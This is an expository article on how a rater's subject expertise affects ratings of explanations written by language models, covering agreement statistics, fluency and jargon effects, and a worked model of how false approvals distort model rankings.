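# Rater expertise and the evaluation of explanations written by language models

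## Explanations, raters and what a rating is supposed to measure

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. People use these models, mostly through chatbots, to explain technical things, such as why a piece of software rejects an input, what a symptom might mean or how a measuring instrument works. The explanations range from one sentence to several pages. Researchers and developers ask people to rate them to find out how good they are. The ratings appear in research papers and public rankings of models, and developers use them to train later models.

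Many raters do not know the subject of the explanations they judge. A specialist is a rater with training or professional experience in that subject. Any other rater is a non-specialist, even an expert in another field. Whether a non-specialist's rating is useful depends first on what it is supposed to measure.

### A sentence with one mistake in it

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to medical questions and had several groups of people look for factual errors in them. One question, written as if by a parent, was whether a teenager's cramps and greasy stools after fatty meals could mean that a treatment isn't working. The chatbot listed inflammatory bowel disease among the possible causes and wrote that either Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis "can cause inflammation in the GI tract, leading to ..."

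This sentence reads well, and half of it is right. Crohn's disease can stop the gut from absorbing fat. Ulcerative colitis usually does not produce greasy stools, because it stays in the colon, past where fat is absorbed. A reader needs to know some anatomy to notice the error, and even medical training may not be enough. GPT-5 flagged it while Cecil and Freedman were using it as a model judge, meaning a language model that rates text in place of a person or alongside one. A medical expert at first found nothing wrong with the sentence. After reading GPT-5's objection, the expert changed the verdict to a major error and wrote "I was initially wrong".

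Other mistakes are easier to catch. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, had GPT-4.1 explain to software testers why two similar inputs make a program behave differently. One explanation claimed that going from the year 199 to the year 200 lengthens the year field from three digits to four. The two outputs, 0199-08-05 and 0200-08-05, appeared beside the explanation, so readers could see that both year fields have four digits.

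A case from aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, falls somewhere in between. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, describe an answer in which Mixtral 8x7B expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", although BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. An attentive outsider might notice that the initials don't match. But the answer also discussed the wrong kind of sound source, and did so consistently, and almost anyone outside the field would miss that error.

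### Five things to measure

Akbarova and colleagues gave their raters one-line definitions of four qualities. An explanation is clear if it is easy to read and grasp, correct if it is factually accurate given its assumptions, complete if it covers the key aspects, and useful if it adds value. In many studies, raters also give an overall preference by choosing which answer is better, all things considered.

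Clarity is the quality that a non-specialist can most obviously judge. Completeness is harder to judge, because noticing that something is missing requires knowing that it exists. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, give the example of two answers about why people go bald on top. A biology specialist preferred the answer with two causes to the answer with one, but pointed out that both had left out genetics.

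Completeness and correctness can also be hard to tell apart. One reviewer in the study by Cecil and Freedman faulted a chatbot for leaving antibiotics and ventilation out of an answer about a child's worsening lung function. Two other reviewers decided that the answer had an omission but no factual error. Stricter reviewers might have counted the omission as a factual error.

Raters may not keep the qualities separate even when the form has a separate scale for each. They gave the false explanation about the year field a median of 3 out of 5 for correctness and 2 for usefulness, so they marked it down more for being unhelpful than for being false.

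A rating of overall preference leaves each rater to decide how much each quality matters, and studies word the question differently. Xu and colleagues compare two earlier projects. One asked which text answered the question better or was more relevant, and the other asked how useful the answer would be to the person who had posed the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful for long answers, and Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, also recommend separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. That goes a little far, because someone choosing between two models needs a ranking. Overall preference is a good measure of what people prefer, but it is misleading when read as a measure of correctness.

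### Validity and reliability

A rating is valid to the degree that it measures what its users say it measures. It is reliable to the degree that repeating it, or having another rater do it, produces the same result. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) treats a rater's agreement with a gold standard as validity and agreement with another rater as reliability. In studies of explanations, the gold standard is a reference label, the judgement that the researchers treat as the truth.

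High reliability does not guarantee that raters are accurate. Suppose two raters sort sentences into "error" and "no error" and agree on a share $p$ of them. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, both may be right or both wrong. Their average accuracy can therefore lie anywhere between $(1-p)/2$ and $(1+p)/2$. With 85% agreement, that is anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The upper limit falls as agreement falls, so low agreement does rule out high average accuracy.

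In Cecil and Freedman's study, at least two first-round raters judged each of 1,741 sections that contained a factual claim. They were unanimous on 77% of these sections, but unanimously found an error in only six. GPT-5 then flagged several hundred sections that no human rater had marked. A separate group of adjudicators, who settled doubtful cases, found an error in most of the sections they reviewed, including some that the first raters had unanimously passed.

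*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports something similar for raters that were all language models. Their scores were very consistent across the questions in a questionnaire, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. (Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items of a questionnaire move together, while Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters.) Across raters, this consistency had almost no correlation with validity (0.02). A model can be consistent by applying one general impression to every item, and people may do this too. The raters in the study by Akbarova and colleagues gave average scores of 3.7 or 3.8 on all four qualities, which fits a general impression but would also fit explanations that were about equally good on each. Some kinds of reliability are more informative. In the depression study, raters whose scores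 held steady when the researchers reworded the instructions tended to be more valid, with a correlation of 0.71.

The reference label can also be misleading. When Cecil and Freedman treated the first raters' unanimous verdicts as the truth, only 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. After medical adjudication, 90% of the same flags did. The second figure probably favours GPT-5 somewhat, because the sections the adjudicators saw were chosen partly on the basis of its flags.

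### Scores, choices and marked errors

The simplest format is a score. Each rater in the survey by Akbarova and colleagues scored twenty explanations of at most 150 characters from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities, which took about an hour. Scores are quick to collect and easy to average, but a rater can approve a long answer without examining every claim in it. Cecil and Freedman collected overall scores and error marks for the same answers and found that the two were only loosely related (a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect match).

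In a paired choice, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Xu and colleagues also asked raters whether the choice had been difficult and required them to write a paragraph explaining it. Wu and Aji allowed ties, made raters wait twenty seconds before they could submit, and included every pair in both orders because some raters favour whichever answer comes first. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. But a paired choice doesn't measure how good either answer is, so a rater may prefer a false explanation because the other is worse.

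Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many such choices into one number per model. Every model starts at about 1000. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score against B is $E_A = 1/(1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400})$, so a 100-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.64. After each comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. $K$ controls the size of the change, and Wu and Aji set it at 32.

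Error marking takes the most work. Cecil and Freedman split each answer at its line breaks, into about eight sections on average. For each section, the rater decided whether it made a factual claim and, if so, whether the claim was accurate, and explained any error in a comment. Unlike a score or a choice, these marks can show where an explanation goes wrong and how badly, though they include only the errors the rater noticed.

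### How to read kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, the percentage of items on which raters give the same verdict, flatters them, because some agreement is luck. Two tossed coins match half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It is calculated from disagreement, as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance.

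Both statistics can be low when raw agreement is high. In a veterinary example from Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. Both said yes to 52 dogs and no to one, and they disagreed on seven, so their agreement was 88%. But because both said yes nearly all the time, chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa is only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the numbers to 27 joint yeses and 26 joint noes, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Shankar and Bangdiwala give a case with 90% agreement and a kappa of −0.05. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that the problem affects all measures of this family.

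Searching for errors in explanations usually produces lopsided data like this. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical adjudicators judged each of 114 suspect sections. Both found an error in 90, neither did in 2, and they split on 22. They therefore agreed 81% of the time. But 202 of their 228 verdicts were "error", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 20.3% of the time. The adjudicators differed 19.3% of the time, which makes their agreement corrected for chance $1 - 0.193/0.203$, or about 0.05.

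These adjudicators gave so few "no error" verdicts that the data contain hardly any evidence about whether they could tell a sound section from a faulty one or were guessing. The 95% confidence interval for alpha runs from −0.12 to 0.27. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category, calculated as twice the number of joint verdicts in that category divided by the same number plus the number of disagreements. The medical adjudicators agreed 89% on errors and 15% on the absence of errors. The first-round raters, whose task was to find errors, saw mostly ordinary sentences and had 85% raw agreement and an alpha of about 0.15. They agreed 91% on the absence of errors but only 23% on errors.

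Papers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "slight" or "substantial". The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and differ between authorities, so the counts are more informative when a paper reports them.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies of model-written text use the word "expert" for very different people:

- Cecil and Freedman's medical experts were professionals whose credentials the recruitment platform Prolific had certified. Their first-round raters were a mixture of medical professionals, students in training for medical professions, and AI researchers.
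- Xu and colleagues required at least a bachelor's degree in the field, plus experience of working in it. These raters judged answers in seven fields, some by people and some by a version of GPT-3.
- Martin-Boyle and colleagues worked with scientists who had between 10 and 45 years of research experience and who judged Mixtral's answers about papers they had written themselves.
- Akbarova and colleagues surveyed 27 software professionals. Only two called themselves experts in the testing technique that the explanations were about, and five did not know it at all.
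- Wu and Aji accepted anyone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The subject of the degree did not matter.

Wu and Aji's experts lacked the specialist knowledge needed to catch technical errors. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they had dropped the mathematics and programming questions and kept those that the general public could follow. But comparing their experts with their crowdworkers can show only what education and care add to a rating, not what knowledge of the subject adds. Their findings and those of Martin-Boyle and colleagues therefore concern different kinds of "experts".

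The groups also differ in how long they spend on each comparison and whether they consult sources. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while those of Xu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes. If the second group catches more errors, the extra time may be part of the reason. Like crowdworkers, AI researchers are non-specialists when they judge medical answers, but Cecil and Freedman told theirs to consult at least one source, which an ordinary crowdworker may never do.

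GPT-3, GPT-4.1 and Mixtral are all far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the error rates from these studies are out of date. It is still hard to compare one study's experts with another's.

### What specialists cost

Specialists are expensive and hard to keep. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per question, or $845 for 260 judgements. Of the 35 candidates they tried out, only 13 qualified and were willing to continue. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers judge all 5,280 comparisons but could afford to have experts judge only 200, even though they defined "expert" loosely. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey of research on automatically generated text in which only 28% of the studies had used domain experts.

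Specialists cost more, but they can catch errors that other raters miss. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had a specialist and a model developer read the same answer about how engineers had tested a microphone array. The developer noted missing detail, while the specialist noticed that the answer left out the main test and got the order of events wrong. Adding more non-specialists would average out careless mistakes but would not supply a fact that none of them knows.

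Cecil and Freedman compromised by sending medical experts only 834 of the 4,377 sections to adjudicate. Each of these had given some reason for suspicion, nearly always because the raters disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. This reduced the adjudication work, but an error that neither the first raters nor GPT-5 noticed could reach the experts only if the researchers had planted it, as they had in 35 of the 834 sections.

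## Why subject knowledge should matter: psychology and arithmetic

A rater who cannot check an explanation still has to score it. Research on how people judge claims and services they don't understand suggests that this rater will rely on surface qualities such as fluency, length, formatting, tone and confidence, which anyone can see without knowing the subject. The rater will then sometimes accept an incorrect explanation as correct. The rate of these false approvals can determine which of two models looks better.

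### Easy reading and apparent truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether it affects belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as expected by chance and the clear ones true significantly more often, even though a statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true.

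The usual explanation is that people treat the ease of taking in a statement as a clue that it is true, because easy statements feel familiar and familiar statements are often true. Besides colour, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list readable fonts and handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent as sources of ease. The clue may be useful in everyday life, but it is much less useful with a language model, which can write as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. The chatbot's false sentence about ulcerative colitis and greasy stools was as easy to read as a true one would have been.

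The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about half a standard deviation for repeating a statement. Half of the statements that Reber and Schwarz used were about obscure cities, and most students probably had to guess at those. So their experiment shows that ease of reading can influence a guess, but not that it can override knowledge. This is one reason to expect fluency to matter most to raters who don't know the subject.

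Longer texts show a similar pattern. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reviews research on the "easiness effect". Non-experts found easier texts more credible than harder ones. They also felt more confident judging for themselves whether a scientific claim was accurate, and in several studies they felt less need to ask an expert. If raters respond the same way, telling them to look things up when unsure may not help much, because a well-written mistake leaves them feeling sure.

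Technical vocabulary complicates this account. In an experiment with 650 people, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* found that jargon made scientific text harder to process even when the text defined the terms. If fluency alone determined ratings, non-specialists would rate technical explanations lower. They sometimes rate them higher, so a different theory is needed to explain those cases.

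### Judging an argument by its cues

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986) distinguishes two routes by which a message can persuade. On the central route, people think about the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on cues they can notice without doing so. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists several common cues, including the speaker's apparent expertise and the number of arguments, whatever their quality. An explanation with eight numbered points and a few technical terms gives readers both of these cues.

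People take the peripheral route when they are unwilling or unable to assess the arguments. Unwillingness is easier to fix, because better pay, a minimum reading time or a request for written reasons can make a careless rater careful. A careful rater would probably notice that 0199 has as many digits as 0200, but a rater who doesn't know where in the gut the body absorbs fat can't work it out by reading more carefully.

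Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute the two routes and argue that persuasion is a single process, in which people use both cues and arguments as evidence for a conclusion. On their account, a non-specialist who trusts a technical tone may be thinking just as hard as a specialist, but with less usable evidence. The two theories have similar implications for rating studies, because under both, a person who can't evaluate the argument gives more weight to everything else.

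A chatbot has no degree or job title, but readers can infer expertise from the explanation itself. *The Message or the Messenger* (2025) describes three studies in which people acted as jurors and read expert testimony. In one, people who read a more satisfying explanation rated the expert's general expertise higher, although the evidence and the conclusion were the same. The expert's credentials had only a weak effect on what people thought of the explanation.

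Hearing that someone else understands a subject can also make people feel that they understand it. In *You Understand, So I Understand* (2025), almost 300 people read about scientific findings and rated their own understanding. Their ratings averaged 3.11 when they were told that scientists understood the finding and 2.70 when told that scientists did not. Being told that scientists understood it also strengthened their belief that the phenomenon existed. A confident tone may have a similar effect by implying that someone understands the subject, though this experiment didn't test tone.

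### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists have studied a similar problem. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added to Phillip Nelson's earlier classification of goods by introducing the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate Nelson's categories with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop (a search good), and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it (an experience good). A car repair is a credence good because the owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that this worry remains after the customer has paid the bill.

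A single explanation can have qualities of all these kinds. Readers can see at once whether it is clear. If it includes a fix for a broken program, they can try the fix and see whether the program runs, though a fix can work even when the explanation of the fault is false. But a parent who reads that ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools may never find out that the claim is wrong.

Asking people to rate an explanation after they have used it helps only if using it exposes the mistake. Practice doesn't help much either, because raters never learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Most economic research on credence goods concerns sellers who exploit their customers' ignorance, for example by charging for unnecessary repairs. Customers would be just as ignorant if the mechanic were honest but mistaken, which is closer to the position of someone reading what looks like an honest mistake by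 a chatbot.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, ran the best-known test of whether impressive but irrelevant material improves people's opinion of an explanation. They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

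Each explanation also came in a version with added neuroscience. In this case, the added text said that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This describes where in the brain the effect happens but doesn't explain why it happens, and the wording was the same in the good and bad versions. Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3.

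All the groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and among 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, so some exposure to the subject was not enough to prevent this. The 48 neuroscience experts did not rate the bad explanations any higher when neuroscience was added, and they found the good explanations less satisfying with it.

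This fits the idea that subject knowledge protects people from surface qualities, but the study has weaknesses. The blogger Neuroskeptic objected in *Critiquing a Classic* that the effects were small and that the groups differed in more than their expertise. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) noted in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* that the versions with neuroscience were longer. The added words also split up the circular sentences, which may have made the circularity harder to notice. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that brain images are persuasive, but the participants saw no images, as Farah and Hook (2013) pointed out in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*.

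### What the replications found

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence at the end and repeated the experiment with 91 undergraduates. On a seven-point scale, the students rated good explanations 0.70 points higher than circular ones. Adding the irrelevant neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, more than the difference between good and circular explanations. A brain image added only another 0.05. Unlike in 2008, the neuroscience raised the ratings of good explanations as well as bad ones.

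A second experiment compared different kinds of irrelevant information. Neuroscience raised ratings by 0.48 points, while a sentence of social science raised them by 0.18, which could have been chance. In a third experiment, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.33 points more than irrelevant material from fields such as genetics and physics. So neither length nor the prestige of natural science fully explains the effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suspect that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. In the second experiment, students who did well on logic problems were better at telling good explanations from circular ones but hardly any better at ignoring the neuroscience, so general reasoning ability may be a poor substitute for knowing what is relevant.

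In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) wrote long and short versions of each explanation to separate the effect of length from that of content. Long explanations scored an average of 0.34 and short ones 0.12, although the extra words added nothing of value. Including neuroscience had an effect of about the same size, independently of length. Replacing plain phrases such as "brain scans" with technical ones such as "fMRI scans" made no difference.

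In another experiment, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins showed people a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equal. People chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience and in 72.0% when both did. When only the bad one contained it, the figure fell to 51.7%. Asked for their reasons, some participants wrote that brain scans seemed more accurate. Others dismissed the neuroscience, including a crowdworker who called it "mumbo jumbo". Non-specialists evidently have some ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, since even in the hardest condition they chose the good one about half the time, with three answers to choose from.

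The evidence on experts is less consistent. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered online study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. As in 2008, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But the experts were not significantly better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experienced academics gave high marks to mere restatements.

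Experts did much better in Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, expert participants there gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. The two samples are hard to compare because Väth and colleagues recruited through a link shared on social media and by email, and only 84 of their participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Together, the studies give stronger evidence that experts resist the appeal of irrelevant details than that they reliably notice when an explanation is empty.

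Väth and colleagues also describe Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but clear effect of neuroscience on lay readers. There is less support for a broader claim, suggested by some earlier work, that people are drawn to any irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce this in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists one replication, which also failed. That replication may have been a weak test, because it did not clearly reproduce the preference for good explanations over bad ones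 either.

The effect of jargon seems to depend on the rest of the explanation. In *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, Cruz and Lombrozo set out to reconcile earlier studies in which jargon helped with others in which it did harm. They then ran nine experiments with 6,698 people for *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025). Jargon could make explanations more satisfying even as it made them harder to understand, because readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the reasoning. People overrated poor explanations with jargon less when they first tried to write an explanation of their own. Researchers could ask raters to do the same, though each rating would take longer.

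People wrote the explanations in the neuroscience studies, and the bad ones were empty rather than false, so the studies do not show how often non-specialists accept false statements from a language model. They do make it reasonable to expect that non-specialists accept them more often than specialists do, and that the rate depends on how the explanation is written.

### How false approvals distort a comparison

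Suppose raters mark each explanation as correct or incorrect. Let $p$ be the share of a model's explanations that really are correct. Raters approve correct explanations at the rate $s$ and incorrect ones at the rate $f$, so $f$ is the rate of false approval. The share of all explanations that they approve, which is the model's measured quality $m$, is

$$m = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p$$

A perfect rater has $s = 1$ and $f = 0$, and $m$ then equals $p$. At the other extreme, a rater who approves correct and incorrect explanations equally often has $s = f$. In that case $p$ drops out of the formula, and the ratings contain no information about correctness. For two models A and B and the same raters,

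$$m_A - m_B = (s-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $s-f$. In an invented example, A is correct 80% of the time and B 60%, so the true gap is 0.20.

| Raters | $s$ | $f$ | Measured quality of A | Measured quality of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Non-specialists, with B more polished | 0.90 | 0.70 for A, 0.85 for B | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

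The specialists measure A's quality at 0.80, which happens to be exactly right because their two kinds of error cancel out. They wrongly reject 5% of the 80% of explanations that are correct and wrongly approve 20% of the 20% that are incorrect, each 4% of the total. They overrate B slightly but preserve most of the gap between the models. The non-specialists are almost as good at recognising correct explanations, but they also approve most of the incorrect ones. They therefore rate both models highly, and the gap shrinks to a fifth of its true size. A third of the B explanations they approve are wrong (0.28 out of 0.82), compared with an eighth of those the specialists approve.

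The models are still ranked correctly in the second row, as they would be by any raters with the same $s$ and $f$ for both models, as long as $s$ is larger than $f$. In the third row, B's writing is more polished, and non-specialists approve 85% of its incorrect explanations. B's measured quality is then $0.90 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times 0.40 = 0.88$, so the worse model ranks higher.

It doesn't take much to reverse the order. If polish raises the false-approval rate for B alone by $\Delta f$, B gains $\Delta f(1-p_B)$, and it overtakes A once this exceeds A's original lead:

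$$\Delta f > \frac{(s-f)(p_A-p_B)}{1-p_B}$$

With the non-specialists, this happens when the rise is more than 0.10. With the specialists, the rise would have to be more than 0.375, taking their false-approval rate for B from 0.20 to nearly 0.58. A small $s-f$ therefore makes real differences harder to see and lets style more easily outweigh what remains of them.

Paired choices can also be distorted in a different way, even when raters make no mistakes about correctness. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%, their errors are independent, and B's explanations are always more polished. Only A is correct in 32% of the pairs and only B in 12%. In the other 56%, both are correct or both are wrong. A rater who picks the correct explanation when only one is correct, and the more polished one otherwise, chooses B in 12% + 56% = 68% of the pairs. On the Elo scale, that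 gives B a lead of about 130 points, although it is wrong twice as often as A. If the rater instead chose at random when both were correct or both were wrong, A would win 60% of the time.

### More raters, same bias

The simplest way to describe the limits of a large panel is to split each rater's error into two parts. One is a bias $b$, which all the raters share, and the other is a random part with variance $\sigma^2$, which differs from rater to rater. If $k$ raters score an explanation independently and a researcher averages the scores, the expected squared error is

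$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. If everyone gives an extra half point for fluent prose, the average of a thousand ratings is still half a point too high.

In the earlier case where B is more polished, A still comes out ahead by chance about a third of the time with 100 ratings per model, but almost never with 10,000. The larger study gives a more precise estimate of the approval rates, 0.88 against 0.86, so anyone who reads them as rates of correctness will be more confident in the wrong conclusion. Even when weak raters put the models in the right order, they need many more ratings to do it. For A's lead to equal twice its standard error takes about 70 ratings per model from the specialists and about 670 from the non-specialists in the second row, so using the non-specialists at a tenth of the price per rating would save almost nothing.

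A majority vote amplifies whatever most raters already tend to do, so it can make non-specialists' judgments less accurate. Suppose nine non-specialists judge each explanation independently. Each approves an incorrect explanation with probability 0.70, so the majority does so with probability of about 0.90. The majority also approves nearly every correct explanation, so A's lead over an unpolished B falls from 0.04 to about 0.02. Nine specialists gain from voting because each is more likely than not to reject an incorrect explanation. Their majority approves only about 2% of incorrect explanations, and A's lead grows from 0.15 to almost 0.20, its true size. In practice the gain for specialists would be smaller, because raters who lack the same piece of knowledge miss the same errors, so their judgments are not fully independent.

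### Correcting for known error rates

When $s$ and $f$ are known, a researcher can rearrange the formula and recover the true share of correct explanations:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For the non-specialists in the second row, it gives $(0.86-0.70)/0.20 = 0.80$ for A and $(0.82-0.70)/0.20 = 0.60$ for B, both exactly right. So non-specialist ratings can be used to measure correctness even when the false-approval rate is high, if that rate is known.

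The correction for each model has to use rates measured on that model's own explanations. A researcher who measured $f$ on A's explanations and applied it to the polished B would calculate $(0.88-0.70)/0.20 = 0.90$, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Using B's own rate gives $(0.88-0.85)/0.05 = 0.60$. But dividing by 0.05 multiplies any sampling error in $m$ by 20, so if raters approved 89% of B's explanations instead of 88%, the estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. For the specialists, the multiplier is only about 1.3.

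Finding $s$ and $f$ requires a set of explanations already known to be correct or incorrect. Specialists could supply it by checking a sample, but they would have to check about 250 explanations from the unpolished B to find 100 incorrect ones. Estimating $f$ from those 100 would still leave a standard error of about 0.09 in B's corrected score. The specialists could estimate B's score more precisely by counting the correct explanations among the 250, with a standard error of about 0.03 if their labels are accurate.

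The correction is therefore worth making mainly when researchers can reuse the same rates for many more explanations, or can easily produce incorrect explanations by planting errors themselves. Planted errors give the right $f$ only if they are about as hard to notice as the model's own.

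## Specialists and non-specialists compared: their ratings and their reasons

The most direct way to test whether subject knowledge changes ratings is to give the same explanations to people with and without it. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) did this with explanations of another program's predictions. According to its abstract, specialists judged a language model's explanations less accurate than ones built from fixed templates, while non-specialists judged the model's more accurate. But the two groups gave the model's text almost the same score for correctness and disagreed mainly about the templates.

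### Explaining a prediction

The program assessed loan applications and people's risk of diabetes. In an earlier study, people asked about its predictions in a chat, and a dialogue system answered by filling in templates. Feustel and colleagues took 20 of these exchanges and had a GPT model write a new answer for each. The paper names GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. They gave the model the person's data, the prediction and the original explanation, and instructed it to invent nothing.

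Each of the four kinds of explanation appeared in five exchanges. A feature-importance explanation states how much each input contributed to the prediction, as calculated by a method called SHAP. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the prediction. An example-based explanation points to similar cases, and a domain-knowledge explanation offers an argument from outside texts, such as one about glucose testing.

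The specialists were nine AI researchers and practitioners. The eleven non-specialists came from the researchers' personal networks. Each rater saw the two answers side by side, scored both from 1 to 5 for coherence, plausibility, usefulness and correctness, and chose a favourite.

These specialists knew about machine learning, not about lending or diabetes. The researchers told everyone to rely only on the information on the screen and to count anything beyond it as incorrect, even if it was plausible. The correctness score therefore measures whether an answer matches the program's data. Knowing how such explanations work makes that check easier, but medical knowledge should not have affected the score.

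### A disagreement about the templates

Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. For usefulness, specialists gave the model 4.19 and the templates 2.94, while non-specialists gave them 3.94 and 2.49. The average scores for correctness were less uniform:

| Kind of explanation | Specialists: template | Specialists: model | Non-specialists: template | Non-specialists: model |
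|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Domain knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Example-based | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Feature importance | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Overall, the specialists rated the templates 0.72 points higher than the model's text (p < 0.01). The non-specialists rated the model's text 0.20 points higher, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42), so the abstract overstates their preference. The non-specialists scored the templates 0.95 points lower than the specialists did, and the model's text only 0.03 points lower.

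Feustel and colleagues conclude that non-specialists rely too much on fluent text that may be inaccurate. If that is right, non-specialists should give the model higher correctness scores than specialists do, but they clearly did so only for the feature-importance explanations. For the other three kinds combined, specialists gave the model a correctness score of 4.10 and non-specialists gave it 3.95.

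A better argument for their conclusion is that the non-specialists were stricter in general. They scored the model's text about a quarter of a point lower than the specialists did on each of the other three qualities, but hardly any lower on correctness, so by their own standards they may have been slightly generous about whether the model was right. Their scores for the templates still stand out more. These were about half a point lower than the specialists' on the other qualities and nearly a full point lower on correctness.

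The templates took their content directly from the program's data, so they were probably accurate, but Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that some were technical and unpolished. Non-specialists seem to have doubted them partly for that reason. Some raters may have been unable to tell whether the templates were accurate, since 3.17 is close to the middle of the scale. In the earlier formula for measured quality, this would lower $s$, the rate at which raters approve correct explanations, rather than raise $f$, the rate of false approval. Either change puts accurate but dry text at a disadvantage against polished text, and checking only for false approvals would miss the drop in $s$.

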